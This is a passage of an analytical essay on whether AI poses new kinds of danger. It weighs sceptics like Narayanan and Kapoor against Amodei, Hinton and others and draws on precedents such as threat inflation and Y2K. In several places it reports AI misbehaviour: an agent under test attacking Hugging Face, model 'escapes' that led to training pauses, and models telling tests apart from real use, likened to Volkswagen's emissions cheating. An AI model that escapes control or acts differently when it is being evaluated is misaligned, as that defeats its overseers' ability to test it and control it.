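Many writers argue about AI as a whole rather than one danger at a time, and their general view often determines how they interpret an unclear case. The best-known sceptics are Narayanan and Kapoor, who reviewed the election deepfakes of 2024 and published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

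### From a model to its effects

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. "Normal" doesn't mean minor here, since the paper counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. It separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products and their adoption. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so the paper predicts that the largest economic effects will take decades.

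Narayanan used programming as an example in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He said that about a third of the work is deciding what to build, a third is writing the code, and a third is checking it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. AI now writes most of the code, yet the number of software engineers is still growing. If AI wrote all the code instantly and nothing else changed, a project would still take two-thirds as long, and the same staff could finish only 50 per cent more projects. Mounk objected that companies built around AI from the start might need fewer people for the rest of the work as well.

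Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or wait for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). Their argument there is instead about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies test their own networks. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download these programs, and they became core tools for defenders.

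In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that when worms first spread across the internet, the balance between attackers and defenders was for a time "completely upset", and teenagers could bring down major websites. A hospital could suffer a great deal during a period like that. They also concede that American governments have been slow to pay for resilience. So existing institutions might be able to cope with AI, but only after someone scales them up.

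Narayanan and Kapoor make their boldest claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025): "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." They say this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with this claim, because OpenAI was only testing its agents and never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent with a route to the internet is already deployed. But then much of the control they hope for would come too late, because deployment would begin inside the laboratory, before customers or regulators see the model.

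Their position has since moved a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published in November, they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and say they take self-improvement seriously. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers began to accept them, the sceptics would have an early warning from their own test.

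### Frazier's threshold

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks most AI harms are familiar but a few are not. In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), he proposes that lawmakers concentrate on what he calls threshold breaches, where AI makes possible something that previously nobody, or only a few well-funded actors, could do. He would leave "boring AI", such as scheduling software, to existing law, partly because small firms can't afford the lawyers that broad rules require.

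Deepfakes fall below his threshold. They are easier to make and more convincing than older fakes, but he sees this as a difference of degree and thinks existing law can deal with them after modest changes. He counts the effect on privacy as new. Privacy law assumes that people can control what they disclose, but AI can infer depression from a person's writing or pregnancy from her purchases. It can also combine harmless datasets into a revealing profile. A person can't withhold consent to share a fact she doesn't yet know about herself, so consent doesn't protect her privacy in these cases.

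This is a good use of the response test, but the qualitative change came before the current generation of AI. Newspapers reported in 2012 that the American retailer Target was predicting its customers' pregnancies from their purchases. Frazier allows that reasonable people may see only an intensification of older privacy problems. He is less careful about biological weapons, claiming that AI represents a true jump because people without significant scientific training could use it to develop them. The trial with novices in Cambridge, which began a few weeks later, gave that claim little support.

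His rule also depends on officials sorting dangers correctly in advance. In 2025 he classed misinformation as a familiar danger, before the experiments in which AI models out-argued champion debaters.

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal want still stronger evidence, including the actual path to disaster. They spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe, and concluded that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. They cite a RAND study that ruled out human extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few warheads, but found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing enough potent greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could commandeer factories to make gases couldn't use them to make warheads. That is a fair objection to the scenario, but the rule that new risks usually resemble old ones can't identify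 the exceptions. Someone who applied it to explosives in 1940 would not have foreseen the atomic bomb.

### Arguments from intelligence and self-improvement

Others think AI will soon outperform humans generally and speed up its own development. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its institutions might not be mature enough to use it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he expected AI to become "better than humans at essentially everything". If he is right, electricity is a poor precedent for AI, because people still had to invent the technologies that came after it.

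In September Amodei went further and called for developers to slow down. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he argued that AI's growing role in building AI could push progress beyond people's ability to understand and control it, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown severe misalignment in practice.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, have related worries and no AI company to promote. Hinton has argued since 2023 that digital minds have an advantage no earlier rival to humans had. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it by exchanging parameters, whereas people have to explain things in words. He also says there are very few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. But Yann LeCun, who shared the award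 with them, thinks these fears are badly exaggerated, so expertise in the field doesn't settle the matter.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, chaired by Bengio, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and reduce their pollution while it lasted. This is only a partial precedent, because Volkswagen's engineers had programmed the cars to cheat, whereas nobody has to program a model to do so. Regulators responded by testing cars on the road as well, much as AI developers now monitor models in use. But monitoring may come too late if a model does great damage the first time it misbehaves.

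The forum post *AI is not normal technology* argues, against the sceptics, that AI could differ from past technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. That is correct, since slow change can still produce something unfamiliar, but it isn't evidence that AI *does* differ. For that, the critics rely mainly on forecasts of what future models will do. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, makes a more immediate argument. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, he accepts their view of the labour market but thinks AI is abnormal because new abilities emerge that even its developers didn't foresee.

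People who disagree about whether AI threats are new can still agree about policy. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) says that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is a general-purpose technology and private companies build it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this contrast. They argue that keeping dangerous models out of circulation would require ever harsher rules, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium for inspectors to track and rivals match the best models within months. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, takes the danger of catastrophic misuse seriously but reaches much the same conclusion.

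In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that it has a fixed probability. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with nearly all of that. Their main disagreement with him is over whether society can wait to act until a model leaves the laboratory.

### Why the claim keeps returning

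*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, describes a cycle in four stages. People start to worry about what a new technology does to the young, and politicians ask scientists for an answer. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start from scratch. Before they finish, people are worrying about a newer technology. The paper begins with a 1941 study by the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema.

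Orben wrote about radio, television and social media, and her cycle explains why such arguments never get settled, but not whether any particular fear is justified. Parts of it fit AI well. For example, developers had replaced the models tested in the Cambridge trial by the time its results appeared.

Political scientists who study threat inflation are more interested in motive. They use the term for attempts to create more concern about a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify. In the late 1950s many American politicians and air force officers claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful. Chaim Kaufmann (2004) argued that the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion survived partly because the government controlled the intelligence, so outsiders couldn't check them. AI developers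 have similar control over evidence. OpenAI, for example, could remove confidential material from the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack. Independent evidence settled the argument about Soviet missiles, and outside evaluators with proper access might do the same for AI.

Inflated warnings can also come before a real danger. In 2011 Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins complained that American officials were predicting cyber-catastrophes without publishing evidence. Six years later the NotPetya attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia, caused about $10 billion in damage. Brito and Watkins were right to ask for evidence, but anyone reassured by the lack of it was unprepared.

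Almost everyone in the AI debate benefits from one answer or the other. A researcher gets more attention for a new danger than for an old one. An official who misses an attack may face an inquiry like the 9/11 Commission's, while one who overspends on a threat that never materialises seldom does. Sceptics have incentives too. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book and have founded a research organisation based on the same outlook. OpenAI has a legal reason to call the Hugging Face attack unprecedented, because a company is less clearly negligent if nobody could have foreseen the harm, and California has the opposite reason to call it foreseeable. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which criticised people for ignoring what the attack implied, disclosed that the journalist's fiancé works at Anthropic.

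### Do companies profit from alarm?

The most common accusation is that AI companies frighten people on purpose. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares them with the tobacco companies, which defended themselves from 1953 by asking for more research into harms that already looked likely. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do the reverse, talking about enormous future dangers so that present ones such as discrimination seem small and only the developers seem able to manage the technology. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but didn't observe it themselves. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's language about extinction and praised its voluntary rules.

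Most of his evidence is about timing, and he admits that a coordinated plan is unlikely. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sign the moratorium letter, so they broke no promise by ignoring it. Still, warnings cost a company little, so if they are only advertising, we would expect companies to issue them but avoid any expensive action.

OpenAI and Anthropic both made expensive decisions in 2026. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It also let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish 91 pages about it, although Platformer pointed out that nobody required OpenAI to reveal so much. Anthropic lost work over its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that the Pentagon labelled Claude a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop them.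 That episode shows that Anthropic will accept losses to keep its rules, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is a new kind of danger.

The pauses are weaker evidence than they look. They lasted 25 days in total, and the first covered only some of OpenAI's training. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, even a complete 25-day stop would set a company back by about a fifth of a doubling. Both pauses also followed embarrassing escapes, which gave OpenAI ordinary reasons to make repairs. Talk of danger didn't keep investors away either. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed a draft for a possible stock market listing and that xAI had raised $20 billion. An agreed slowdown could even benefit the leading companies if it stopped rivals from catching up.

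So the charge explains fairly well why companies issue warnings when doing so requires little sacrifice, but it doesn't explain well why they shelve products. A company that profits from a warning may still be right, as Hoffman was when he forecast far deadlier terrorist attacks.

### False alarms and missed breaks

A government that acts on a false alarm can restrict useful technology as well as waste money. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later officials undid most of these controls, and encryption now protects online banking. False alarms also make later warnings less believable. Amodei complains that people making sensational claims in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. Regli writes in *Assessing the Risks of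 AI* that attention to extinction can distract from less dramatic harms that are already growing.

When people miss a real break from the past, they keep relying on a defence that no longer works, as airline crews did on 11 September 2001. That mistake can do far more harm than a false alarm, so many false alarms may be worth tolerating to avoid it. Suppose a disaster would do $50 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $1 billion would prevent 80 per cent of it. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 2.5 per cent. At that chance, an average of 39 in 40 warnings would be followed by no disaster, even if everyone ignored them. A run of unfulfilled warnings is therefore weak evidence that people were wrong to give them.

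However, the calculation needs a probability, and nobody has a good one for the worst AI scenarios. *At a glance* lists a 2024 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor called estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to inform policy. If people can choose any probability they like, they can justify almost any rule by multiplying it by a large enough loss.

One way to deal with poor estimates is to consider which mistakes people can undo. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says that the conditions that could trigger an AI catastrophe are still poorly understood. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing models before deployment and keeping a way to shut them down. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a similar argument. It treats it as uncertain whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, so it would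 restrict only development that could cause serious and irreversible damage. Building resilience also makes sense by this standard, because faster vaccines would be useful even if no one ever used AI to make a weapon.

### The Year 2000 problem

Past warnings are hard to learn from when people acted on them. Many twentieth-century programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and hospitals might fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies worldwide spent, by common estimates, between $300 billion and $600 billion on repairs. Little went wrong on the day, and many people decided that the threat had been a hoax.

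Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less on preparing for the Y2K bug than the United States or Britain, and many small businesses also spent little, yet they had few serious failures. This gave sceptics a better argument than the quiet New Year did. The economist John Quiggin argued that in most cases it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke. Defenders of the effort, such as the British software engineer Martyn Thomas, replied that they had fixed many faults that would have caused real damage. Countries that spent less often depended less on computers, and they could use corrected software that others had paid for.

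Some faults did get through. A program in northern England miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 were wrongly told they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome. The comparison between countries suggests that many organisations overspent, but not that engineers invented the problem. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail, so their evidence of the danger didn't depend on what happened in January.

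The same difficulty now affects the warnings about Claude Mythos Preview. If few serious attacks follow, Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger, or Project Glasswing's members may have repaired the flaws in time. Records of which flaws they repaired, and whether a model could exploit those flaws beforehand, would help show which explanation is right.
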